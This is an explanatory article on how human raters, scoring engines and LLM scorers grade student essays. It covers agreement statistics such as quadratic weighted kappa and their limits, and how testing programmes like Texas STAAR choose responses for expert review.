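# How expert review catches errors in the automated scoring of written work

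## How people and machines score written work

A student's written response on a test or in a course may be a one-sentence answer to a science question or an essay of several hundred words. In most cases no answer key can settle the score, so a person or a program has to judge the response. For decades trained people scored all of these responses. Computer programs now do a large part of the scoring, and experienced people spend some of their time checking the programs' scores. An expert reviewer here means an experienced person who examines a response because its score needs checking or because someone disputes the score.

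One reason for the move to automated scoring is the volume of work to be scored. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, when a program took over the initial scoring.

Automated scoring goes back to the 1960s, when the American educational psychologist Ellis Page developed Project Essay Grade, which predicted writing quality from surface statistics such as word frequency and essay length. According to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), the program's scores correlated with those of human raters about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other. Later programs added measures of cohesion and syntax. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, then made it easier to handle context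 across a long text. In recent years, researchers have begun to give essays to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and ask for a score.

### Human scoring

A rater, the person who first scores a response, judges it against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria and score levels. Holistic scoring gives one score to the whole response. For example, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), prints a five-level rubric that runs from "fundamental deficiencies in writing" up to a well-articulated response with a clear meaning. Analytic scoring gives a separate score for each criterion. The writing section of the ACT, an American college admissions test, gives scores from 1 to 6 for each of ideas and analysis, development and support, organization, and language use. The terms are sometimes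 used more loosely. Texas describes its scoring as holistic, although its essay rubric awards points separately for two traits.

Two raters need more than a rubric to reach the same score. In the ETS illustration, a 4 is "generally well-developed" and a 3 is competent but "obviously flawed", and many essays fit both descriptions. Experts therefore read a set of real responses, agree on a score for each, and use them as exemplars to show raters what a 3 or a 4 looks like. ETS recommends exemplars that cover different styles and approaches at every level, along with unusual responses such as off-topic ones. In its scoring guide for a high-school English test, Texas Education Agency (2026) includes real student essays with notes that apply the rubric's language to each. Such a note is a rationale, meaning the stated reasons for a score, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

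Raters then train on this material. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes how this works in Massachusetts. Raters first answer the test question themselves, then go through the rubric and sample responses, score a practice pack, discuss the scores, and score a qualifying pack. A rater who fails to score the qualifying responses accurately in two attempts may not score that question. ETS (2010) advises that even raters with the right content knowledge need training in the procedures for the particular test.

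*CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how the ACT programme combines two raters' scores for an essay. If the scores match or differ by one point, the programme adds them, so an essay given a 3 and a 4 for organization gets 7 on a scale from 2 to 12. If the raters had given 2 and 5, a third person would have done a "resolution read" and determined the final score. This is adjudication, in which a further and usually more senior judge settles a disagreement between two scores.

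Rules for adjudication, the process of resolving disagreements between scores, vary, and the choice of rule affects the final score. ETS describes a hypothetical admissions test in which a person and a program each score the essay. If their scores differ by more than one point, a second person scores it, and the final score is the average of all three. If the first two scores are 2 and 5 and the third is 4, averaging gives 3.67, while using only the third score gives 4. ETS also cautions that discarding the outlying score after adjudication is sometimes a mistake.

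Supervisors check raters during scoring by slipping essays with known consensus scores into the queue and by rescoring some of each rater's work. The rescoring is a blind review if the supervisor does not see the earlier score. ETS considers blindness important if the programme wants to use the second score in reliability statistics that assume independent ratings.

### Scoring engines

A scoring engine is a program that developers train on human-scored responses to predict the score a human would give. ETS breaks the process into two steps. One algorithm extracts quantities called features from the text, and another converts them into a score. In e-rater, ETS's own engine, the features include measures of grammar, usage, mechanics and vocabulary. Some other engines just record whether particular sequences of letters or words occur in the response, and these features have no direct link to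 any quality a writing teacher would name.

Since 2022, ACT has used a scoring engine for one of the two ratings on some of its essays, while a person gives the other. The current version, CRASE5, computes 39 features for each essay. Wood and colleagues trained it by fitting a gradient-boosted regression to 8,862 essays on 16 topics that people had scored. This method typically adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. They tested the result on 5,128 essays about 11 other topics, because the engine also needs to score essays well when the test introduces a new topic.

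The predicted score for the example essay is a decimal, say 3.589. The developers convert decimals to whole scores so that the distribution of whole scores matches the first human rater's. If that rater gave 4% of the training essays a 1, the lowest 4% of the predictions become 1s, and so on up the scale. Whether 3.589 becomes a 3 or a 4 therefore depends on how many essays the rater placed at each level. The rubric's line between a 3 and a 4 matters only to the extent that the rater followed it.

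Newer engines do not use hand-made features. In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) trained language models that form their own numerical representation of a text. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human scores, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. As with the older engines, the wording of the rubric affects the prediction only through the scores of the people who applied it.

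### LLM scorers

An LLM scorer is a large language model that receives a rubric and a response, together with a request for a score and often for a rationale. The user may add a few exemplars to the instructions, but the method does not require thousands of scored essays. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) stress that the resulting score is not a prediction of a human rating, as an engine's score is. The model generates it from the rubric and the response, in the same way that it generates any other text. (Developers can also train a language model further on human scores. It then works much more like an engine.)

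A reviewer can check a score more closely when the scorer also lists the evidence for it. ETS gives an example rubric for an invented social studies test: 2 points for two accurate pieces of evidence, 1 point for one, and 0 for none. If an engine returns only a 2, a reviewer who doubts it can do little except score the response again, with no explanation for any difference between the two scores. If an LLM scorer returns a 2 and lists the two pieces of evidence, the reviewer can check whether both are in the response, whether they are accurate, and whether they are really the same piece in different words. Any of these checks may fail even when the score of 2 is right.

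A reviewer can inspect the feature values in an engine like e-rater, and Zhang and colleagues used a technique called DecompX to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. This information describes the calculation but seldom gives a reason in the rubric's own terms. Casabianca and colleagues rank LLM scorers as less transparent than feature-based engines, but liken their stated reasoning to an expert's annotation, which other experts can review. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) analyses rationales from LLMs and human raters to find out where scores become inconsistent. However, a model's rationale is a set of claims about the response and may not accurately describe how the model arrived at the score.

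### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores remain when the rater, the occasion or the version of the test changes. Validity is how well evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. A program that only counted words would be perfectly reliable, since it would give the same essay the same score every time. But it would not be a valid measure of writing, because a student's score would rise if they repeated a paragraph and fall if they cut a clumsy one.

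Such a program might still appear to score well, because better essays are often longer and its scores would tend to rise and fall with those of human raters. Page's program did well with statistics not much more detailed than a word count. ETS similarly notes that reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly, even though they measure different things. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the other usual measures of agreement cannot rule out this kind of error by themselves.

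### Three sources of discrepancy

A discrepancy is a difference between two scores for the same response, or between a score and the rationale, rubric or text that should support it. If a machine gives an essay a 2 and a person gives it a 4, the error has three possible sources, of which the machine is the most obvious.

ETS gives a good reason to be suspicious of machine scoring. If a programme assigns raters to essays at random, the differences between two raters reflect personal habits, such as being severe or forgiving bad spelling, and these will be related to the kind of student who wrote the essay only by chance. A machine scores every essay the same way. If it undervalues a style that is common in one group of students, the whole group loses marks, and a second machine reading won't correct the error.

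But the human score may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues list bias, fatigue and differing interpretations among the known weaknesses of human scoring. Most studies of LLM scorers still treat human ratings as the benchmark. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of such studies, warns that low agreement can come from poor human ratings as well as from a weak model. A reviewer who examines only disagreements is unlikely to find an error that all the raters share, because it produces no discrepancy between them and an engine trained on their scores will reproduce it.

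The third source is the rubric. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric in which a score of 3 required "a thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. Raters had to decide for themselves what counted as thorough or clear. The revised version required the relevant concept and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

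Evidence from outside education supports this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people who label texts for research. The models differed from the human labels mainly on texts that the humans had also disagreed about, and they disagreed more with one another on those texts too. The study concludes that much of the disagreement stems from ambiguity in the text or in the coding instructions. The texts were not student essays, and a model can still be wrong in any single case. But the finding suggests that when an essay's score is disputed, it is useful to ask whether a second person would have disputed it too.

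### Where people enter the process

People can catch errors at four points. Before scoring, they write the rubric, choose the exemplars and produce the human scores the engine depends on, so a mistake at this stage can affect every essay that follows. During scoring, they give second readings and settle disagreements between scores. In Massachusetts, a machine scores essays in grades 3–8 first and people rescore 10% of them, while every grade 10 essay gets one machine score and one human score. Other programmes select the responses that most need a human reader. Texas, for example, selects those its engine scores with low confidence.

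After scoring, experts can compare whole sets of results, as NZCER (2026) did when it reviewed New Zealand's automated text scoring against human marks. Finally, families or schools can appeal a score, which lets them, rather than the testing programme, choose which essay is reviewed again. In Texas, a school district can ask for a person to rescore a response, on its own initiative or because a parent is concerned, and the state waives the fee if the score changes (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023).

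## What agreement statistics show and hide

Before a testing programme relies on a machine's scores, it usually runs the machine on responses that people have already scored and measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. There may be thousands of responses, too many for experts to discuss one by one, so the programme bases much of its decision on a few summary statistics. However, very different errors can produce almost the same statistics.

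### The basic measures

Exact agreement is the percentage of responses that get the same score from both scorers. Adjacent agreement is the percentage that get scores no more than one point apart. Both are easy to understand, but a poor program can do well on them. Suppose 70 of 100 essays deserve a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. A program that gave every essay a 2 without reading it would have 70% exact agreement, and its score would be within one point on every essay except those that deserve a 4.

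Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed exact agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement the two scorers would reach if each kept its own proportions of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s but assigned them at random. For the program that always gives a 2, both are 70%, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

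Kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a 1 against a 4 counts no more than a 1 against a 2. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure in research on essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* is one of many papers that use it, and *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

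O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of responses that get score i from one scorer and j from the other, E<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected by chance, and k is the number of score levels. The numerator is the observed weighted disagreement, and the denominator is the weighted disagreement that random matching would produce. The divisor (k−1)² appears in both and cancels out.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It shows whether the machine scores too high or too low overall. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the SMD can be 0 even when many scores are wrong.

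### Two engines with the same QWK

An invented example shows how much agreement statistics can leave out. Human raters score 100 essays, giving 10 of them a 1, 40 a 2, 40 a 3 and 10 a 4. Two engines then score the same essays.

| Human score | Essays | Engine A gives | Engine B gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | ten 2s | eight 1s, two 2s |
| 2 | 40 | forty 2s | two 1s, twenty-eight 2s, ten 3s |
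| 3 | 40 | forty 3s | ten 2s, twenty-eight 3s, two 4s |
| 4 | 10 | ten 3s | two 3s, eight 4s |

Engine A makes 20 errors of one point each, so its squared disagreements add up to 20. The chance figure is the total we would expect if its 50 twos and 50 threes were shuffled among the essays. Each essay would then be equally likely to get a 2 or a 3. The average squared gap would be 2.5 for essays that humans scored 1 or 4, and 0.5 for essays they scored 2 or 3. The expected total is 20 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.5 = 90, so QWK is 1 − 20/90, or 0.78.

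Engine B makes 28 one-point errors. Its scores are as spread out as the human scores, so shuffling them would produce a higher total disagreement of 130. Its QWK is 1 − 28/130, or 0.785.

Both engines have an SMD of 0 and adjacent agreement of 100%. Engine A looks better on exact agreement (80% against 72%) and Cohen's kappa (0.67 against 0.58). Yet it scores all 20 of the weakest and strongest essays wrongly, while Engine B scores 16 of them correctly. If 2 were the passing score, Engine A would pass every student who should have failed. A Cambridge-led study, described in a later section, found marks compressed towards the middle in real machine scoring too.

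Experts could find Engine A's error by reading a few of the weakest essays, and its developers could probably reduce it by changing how they convert decimal predictions into whole scores. Engine B's errors don't follow a pattern like this, so reviewers would have to check essay by essay to find them.

### The customary thresholds

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out the usual standards. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, a gap called degradation. The standardized mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores should be no more than 0.15 in either direction. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the second rule. If two people agree with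 a kappa of 0.80 and the machine agrees with a person at 0.60, the degradation is 0.20, twice the limit.

The 0.70 threshold is based on correlation. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that a correlation of 0.70, squared, is 0.49, so the machine accounts for roughly half of the variance in human scores. It is hard to see why half should be enough for one test and not for another, and Liu and colleagues call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary". For their own low-stakes science items, they used a looser scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as good.

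Engines A and B would pass the first and third tests, and would pass the second if the human raters' own QWK was no higher than about 0.88. The SMD limit also allows some one-sided error. The human scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.81, so an engine could give 12 essays in 100 an extra point, make no errors in the other direction, and stay just inside the 0.15 limit.

Williamson and colleagues treat agreement as one of five kinds of evidence, not as sufficient on its own. The others are how well the machine's abilities fit the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, how well the scores generalize across tasks and test forms, and what the consequences are for test takers, including subgroups. The agreement statistics are easier to apply than the rest of the framework and are more widely used. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024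 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists exact agreement, QWK and a standardized measure among its evaluation metrics.

### How the scale and the mix of scores change QWK

QWK depends on features of the test as well as on the quality of the scoring. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) illustrate this with three essays in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. One rater scores the essays 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters had given the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK would rise above 0.78, although their disagreement about the first two essays would be the same.

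They then tried this on ASAP, a widely used public collection of American school essays, most of them scored by two raters. Before training a model, a researcher has to combine the two scores into one, and may use the higher score, the mean or the sum. For one set of essays, a model that Doewes and colleagues trained by gradient boosting reached a QWK of 0.68 with the higher score or the mean, and 0.70 with the sum. For another set, a simpler regression model reached 0.66 with the mean and 0.74 with the sum. Summing lengthens the scale, which was enough for both models to meet the 0.70 threshold even though the raters' scores had not changed. Unweighted kappa fell, because exact matches are harder on a longer scale. Linearly weighted kappa, which counts a two-point error twice as much as a one-point error, was the most stable of the three. A programme that switched to it would need a new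 threshold, since 0.70 was set for QWK.

The second problem is the kappa paradox, in which scorers agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. Doewes and colleagues list 1,000 pairs of scores, and in almost all of them both raters give a 9. The raters disagree on only four responses (the paper reports 99.8% agreement, but its lists give 99.6%), yet the quadratic weighted kappa is 0.488.

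The low QWK in this example is partly justified. A program that gave every response a 9 would also match the first rater on 996 of the 1,000, but its QWK would be exactly 0. When nearly every response deserves the same score, only the few exceptions can show whether a scorer can tell good work from bad, and the raters mostly disagree about those. The low value reflects that disagreement but poorly describes how most students fared, which is why Doewes and colleagues want both figures reported.

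Prevalence, the share of responses at each score, has a less extreme effect in ordinary data. Doewes and colleagues took a model's results on an ASAP task with scores from 0 to 3, where exact agreement was 66% and QWK was 0.765. They then moved agreements from other scores to the score of 1, without changing the total number of agreements. QWK fell to 0.599, so a model that had passed would now fail. In the last version, 1,000 of the agreements were on one of the middle scores and 5 were on a score at the end of the scale. When the researchers swapped those two numbers, QWK rose to 0.855. The denominator of the QWK formula is the disagreement expected from random matching, which is small when scores bunch in the middle, so each real error lowers QWK more.

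In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) test QWK on one public dataset and others they constructed. They find that dataset size, class imbalance (some scores being much more common than others) and score range can each make QWK unstable or misleading. Engine B illustrates the effect of size. Four more one-point errors would lower its QWK by about 0.03 in a sample of 100 essays and by about 0.12 in a sample of 25. Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. They also note that researchers have kept using QWK despite two decades of repeated criticism.

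*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) raises another objection, that the squared penalty is fixed and may not match what the rubric means. A different measure of chance would not solve this problem. If 3 is the cut score, the lowest passing score, the penalty is the same for an error between 2 and 3 as for one between 3 and 4, although only the first changes whether the student passes.

### Errors in the human scores

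All these measures treat the human score as the standard, although raters make mistakes. Classical test theory, the usual statistical account of such mistakes, describes each score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a response would get from all the raters who might have scored it. Nobody can observe it, but if two randomly chosen raters score the same responses independently, the size of their disagreements shows how large the errors must be.

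In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020), Loukina, Madnani and colleagues simulated how rater errors affect a machine's apparent quality. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses, then added random errors to create 200 raters of varying consistency and 25 scoring systems. They then compared a single set of scores from one good system with the average of two raters. The correlation was 0.86 when the raters came from the most consistent group and 0.69 when they came from the least consistent.

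Agreement statistics can mislead even when human–machine agreement is compared with human–human agreement. The machine agreed with the raters' average more than the raters agreed with each other, by about 0.05 with consistent raters and by 0.30 with inconsistent ones. A programme with poor raters could therefore conclude that its machine was far better than a person. When Loukina and colleagues tested different systems against raters of different quality, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones.

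Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, asks how high QWK could go if the machine made no errors at all. Suppose the benchmark score is the average of two raters. Its reliability, ρ<sub>Y</sub>, is the share of its variance that comes from true scores:

$$\rho_Y = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Here σ<sub>T</sub>² is the variance of the true scores and σ<sub>ε</sub>² is the error variance of one rater. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance. A machine that predicted every true score perfectly would correlate with this benchmark at only √ρ<sub>Y</sub>. If the machine's scores also have the right mean and spread, QWK approximately equals the correlation, so √ρ<sub>Y</sub> is the ceiling for QWK too.

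Uto derives a second ceiling, √(ρ<sub>1</sub>ρ<sub>Y</sub>), for a machine with errors as large as one human rater's, where ρ<sub>1</sub> is the reliability of a single rater. If rater error is as large as the real variation between essays, ρ<sub>1</sub> is 0.50 and ρ<sub>Y</sub> is 0.67. Two raters would then agree at about 0.50, a machine as good as one rater would reach 0.58, and a perfect machine would reach 0.82.

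Uto found nearly identical numbers in ELLIPSE, a public set of essays by English learners, with separate scores for six traits such as grammar and cohesion. The table gives averages for ELLIPSE and ASAP.

| QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Between two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Ceiling for a machine as accurate as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Ceiling for a perfect machine | 0.926 | 0.816 |
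| Uto's own model, based on the language model BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The developers of the stronger models arranged their data somewhat differently, so their results are not strictly comparable with the ceilings. Still, Uto concludes that current models may already agree with the benchmark about as well as a single rater would in many settings, but that they remain well short of the perfect machine. In simulations with known true scores, the estimated ceiling was close to the QWK that a perfect machine achieved. When the raters made fairly large errors, for example, the estimate was 0.901 and the actual QWK was 0.890.

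A single threshold of 0.70 looks odd given these results, because a machine as accurate as a trained rater would fail it on ELLIPSE, while a machine noticeably less accurate than a rater would pass it on ASAP. The results also explain how a machine can agree with a human benchmark more closely than two people agree with each other without being better than an expert. An average of two scores contains less error than either score alone, so it is easier to match.

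Uto's calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If raters share a bias, averaging their scores does not remove it, and Uto warns that the real ceiling may then be lower than the estimate. The true score is itself an average over raters, so it includes any bias they all share, and a machine with the same bias will seem more accurate because of it.

The data that researchers receive may not show where raters differed. Gaudeau (2025) notes in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* that the usual practice is to merge raters' differing scores into a single "gold-standard" label. A 3 that both raters gave then looks the same as a 3 that settled a disagreement between a 2 and a 4.

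### The 2012 claim that machines matched human raters

A well-known dispute centred on the choice of human benchmark. In April 2012 Mark Shermis, then a dean at the University of Akron, presented a study with Ben Hamner that compared nine companies' scoring engines on essays from the ASAP competition. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones. In a press release, the university reported "virtually identical levels of accuracy", and newspapers and magazines repeated the claim.

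Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that their study compared each human reader with the other reader, but compared the machines with a "resolved" score that combined the two readers' scores. In four of the eight essay sets, the resolved score was simply the higher of the two, so a machine, unlike a human reader, could improve its results by rounding up whenever it was in doubt.

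One essay set allowed a fairer test because its resolved score was the first reader's score alone, so both the second reader and the machines could be compared with it. On the content and style of those essays, the second reader's QWK was 0.80, and the machines' ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Across the study, 28 of the machines' 81 QWK values were below 0.70, compared with one of the human readers' nine. Perelman also points out that four of the sets tested understanding of a reading passage rather than writing ability, and that the study reported no tests of statistical significance.

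The choice of statistic also affected whether the machines or the readers showed higher agreement. On the first essay set, the two readers gave the same score to 64% of the essays, while the best machine matched the resolved score on only 47%. But the median machine had a QWK of 0.78, against 0.73 for the readers. Each reader scored from 1 to 6, while the resolved score ran from 2 to 12, and a longer scale makes exact matches less likely and a high QWK more likely, as Doewes and colleagues later found.

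Perelman concluded that the data gave some, though not conclusive, support to the view that the human readers were more reliable. The engines of 2012 are also poor evidence about current ones. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) describes the original ASAP data as arguably "saturated", meaning that further gains on it are not very informative, and uses a newer collection. But the objection about unequal comparisons still applies whenever a study reports that a machine has beaten human–human agreement.

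### Values reported for LLM scorers

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Forty of them reported QWK, with values from −0.10 to 0.97. Setting aside the extremes, the reviewers put the typical range at 0.30 to 0.80. They did not calculate an average because some studies reported only their best result, others a mean, and others dozens of values for different models and instructions.

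Agreement can depend heavily on the instructions a model is given. The lowest QWK, −0.10, came from Google's Bard when researchers gave it only a description of the rubric and its score levels. Adding example essays from low to high scores raised Bard's QWK to 0.32 and ChatGPT's from 0.14 to 0.53. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the range is probably a poor guide to today's models. The studies also used different scales, mixes of scores and raters, so a QWK of 0.75 in one does not necessarily mean better scoring than 0.60 in another.

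### Faults beneath a good overall score

A model can agree with human raters on the overall score and still score individual traits poorly. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested language models on three essay collections. Strong models reached a QWK of about 0.6 on holistic scores, but were consistently much harsher than human raters on grammar and conventions. Reviewers can correct for a steady bias like this once somebody has measured it, but they can't detect it from the holistic figure.

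Liu and colleagues describe an older example from algebra word problems. A program agreed with people 91% of the time about whether an answer was correct, but only 71% of the time about which errors it contained. The second figure is the relevant one for a student who wants to know what went wrong.

Combining several item scores into a test score can also hide scoring errors. Casabianca and colleagues (2023) took data from 11,532 school students on an English proficiency test and deliberately degraded the machine scores for one writing task, which carried 0 to 2 points. In the most degraded version, the share of zeros fell from 7% to 1% and QWK fell from 0.90 to 0.57. Yet 96.8% of students were placed at the same performance level on the full test as when humans scored that task. On a shortened test, where the task counted for more, the figure was 90%. A programme that checked only final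 results might never notice that the machine had almost stopped giving zeros.

In another version they raised the machine's average by more than half a standard deviation of the true scores. QWK fell only to 0.78, still well above the threshold, though the SMD rule would have flagged the problem. Casabianca and colleagues favour another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which estimates how much better the machine predicts true scores than someone who gave every response the average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. One real test item they mention had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both excellent by the usual standards, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. PRMSE corrects for random rater error, but calculating it requires a sample of responses with two human scores, and it has no generally accepted threshold.

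No statistic can show how a machine scores kinds of writing that are missing from the sample. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports an experiment that altered up to a quarter of a response. Human raters lowered their scores by three or four points on a ten-point scale, while the engines took off two points at most and added one for some alterations. The engines predate current language models, and ordinary students do not write deliberately damaged essays, but a high QWK on normal essays did not reveal the problem.

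### Why programmes still use the statistics

Agreement is still worth calculating despite these limits. Once people have scored a sample, the statistics take little work to compute, and a very low value usually indicates a problem with the machine, the raters or the rubric. They are also useful for comparing two engines on the same essays with the same human scores, because the scale, the mix of scores and the raters' errors are then identical. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the ordinary measures ranked the systems correctly when every system was compared with the same pair of raters, but were less reliable when the raters differed.

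Agreement statistics are especially good at detecting drift, a gradual change in how a machine or a group of raters scores. If QWK falls from 0.80 to 0.70 from one month to the next while the rubric and scale stay the same, someone should find out why. The cause may be harmless, such as a new group of students whose scores cluster in the middle. A table of machine scores against human scores, like the one for Engines A and B, would show whether that had happened. Doewes and colleagues recommend looking at this table in any case, and it takes no more space than a paragraph of statistics.

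### Further evidence for LLM scorers

An LLM scorer does not predict human ratings unless developers have trained it on human scores, so evidence that human raters were well trained does not support its scores as it does an older engine's. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence with generative AI than with older engines.

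The programme should document why it chose a particular model, what instructions it gave and what happened when it tried other wording, since small changes can greatly affect the output. It should also show that the model scores consistently, both when it scores the same responses again and over time, and work out how any variation affects the reliability of the scores students receive. It should still compare the model's scores with human ratings, both before it starts using the model and during live scoring. It should also make comparisons for separate groups of students and check whether the model's scores relate to other test results as human scores do.

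The rest requires experts to read responses. They should examine unusual ones, such as those that are off topic, in the wrong language or copied from the question, to check that an answer worth 0 does not get a 2. They should compare the model's stated reasoning with the definition of the skill the test is meant to measure and, where possible, with an expert's own notes on the same response. They should also review and annotate machine-scored responses at every score level. For Engine A, this last step alone would reveal the problem, because the machine gave no essay a 1 or a 4.

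## Choosing which responses a person reviews

A programme that scores millions of responses by machine can pay people to read only some of them. If nobody reads a response, an error in its score usually stands unless the student's family or school appeals. The rule for choosing responses therefore largely determines which errors the programme can find. Most programmes combine several rules.

### Selection rules

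A random sample gives every response the same chance of selection. It is the best way to measure accuracy, because the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate among all responses. But it is an inefficient way to correct errors. If 5% of scores are wrong, readers spend 95% of their time on scores that are right. A random sample can also miss a rare fault. If one response in 5,000 has the fault, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

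A condition code is a label for an unusual response, such as one that is off topic, too short or copied. Programmes often send these responses to people because an engine trained on ordinary essays has little basis for scoring them. However, the codes cover only the kinds of unusual response that someone has defined. For example, a response that copies a reading passage word for word may trigger a code, but a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase may not.

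Low-confidence routing sends reviewers the responses on which the machine is least likely to match a human score. Many of these fall between two score levels or contain language that was rare in the training responses. Reviewers find more errors per hour this way than in a random sample, but they never see high-confidence scores that are wrong.

Some programmes review responses near a cut score because a small error there can turn a fail into a pass. A one-point error changes the result only if the machine's score is right beside the cut score, so reviewing a narrow band catches most of the small errors that change a result. This method can miss large errors, however. If the cut score is 10 out of 16 and the machine gives 14 to a fluent essay that deserves 8, the essay will be outside the band.

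Reviewing extreme scores is useful because very weak and very strong responses are usually rare, so an engine has few examples to learn from. But this rule normally relies on the engine's scores, so reviewers will see an ordinary essay that the engine gave a 4, the top score, but not an excellent essay that it gave a 3.

The last common rule is to review responses on which two independent scores are far apart. The scores may come from two people, two models, or a person and a machine. A large gap shows that at least one score is wrong, and it can reveal a careless human reading as well as a machine error. But the programme has to obtain a second score for every response it wants to check, and the rule misses errors that both scorers make.

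### An example with 10,000 essays

Suppose a machine scores 10,000 essays and gets 500 seriously wrong. The programme can afford to have people read 1,000 of the essays, and we assume the readers recognise every serious error they see.

If the programme picks the 1,000 responses at random, the readers will find about 50 errors. They will correct only a tenth of the errors, but they can estimate that about 5% of all scores are wrong, give or take roughly 1.3 percentage points.

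Suppose 500 of 10,000 automated scores are wrong, and the programme picks the 1,000 essays whose scores have the lowest confidence. If 20% of those scores are wrong, the readers will find 200 errors, about four times as many as in a random sample of 1,000. The other 300 errors are among the 9,000 essays that nobody reads, and the readers can't tell how many there are. If they applied the 20% rate to the whole batch, they would estimate 2,000 errors, and if they assumed the confident scores were all right, they would estimate 200.

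The programme could solve this problem by having readers also review a random sample of 500 from the remaining 9,000. They would expect to find about 17 more errors, or 3.3% of the sample. This would suggest that the 9,000 originally contained about 300 errors, although the margin is wide, from about 160 to 440. The extra 500 readings would correct few scores, but without them the programme could not estimate the error rate in nine-tenths of its results.

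### The Texas system in spring 2024

Texas uses both kinds of sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 responses to the state's reading and writing tests. The tests had 16 short-answer questions, worth one or two points each, and eight essay questions. Readers score an essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar. Two readers' scores are added, so the maximum is 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions.

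The process had six steps:

1. Before the test, the contractor Cambium Assessment trained its engine for each question on human-scored responses from earlier trials.
2. The engine scored every response. It gave an automatic 0 to responses with certain condition codes.
3. About 10% of the remaining responses went to human raters at random.
4. Responses with other condition codes went to expert raters, and responses below the 10th percentile for confidence went to human raters.
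5. Cambium retrained the engine on some of the randomly chosen responses, now with human scores, and used it to rescore every response.
6. If the retrained engine flagged further responses as unusual or low in confidence, these also went to people.

The human raters did not see the engine's score, and their score was final. The engine's score stood for the other 72% of responses.

| Reason for human scoring | Responses | Share of all responses |
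|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Condition code | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The low-confidence share is well above 10% because the original engine and the retrained engine each flagged about 10% of the responses, and the two sets only partly overlapped.

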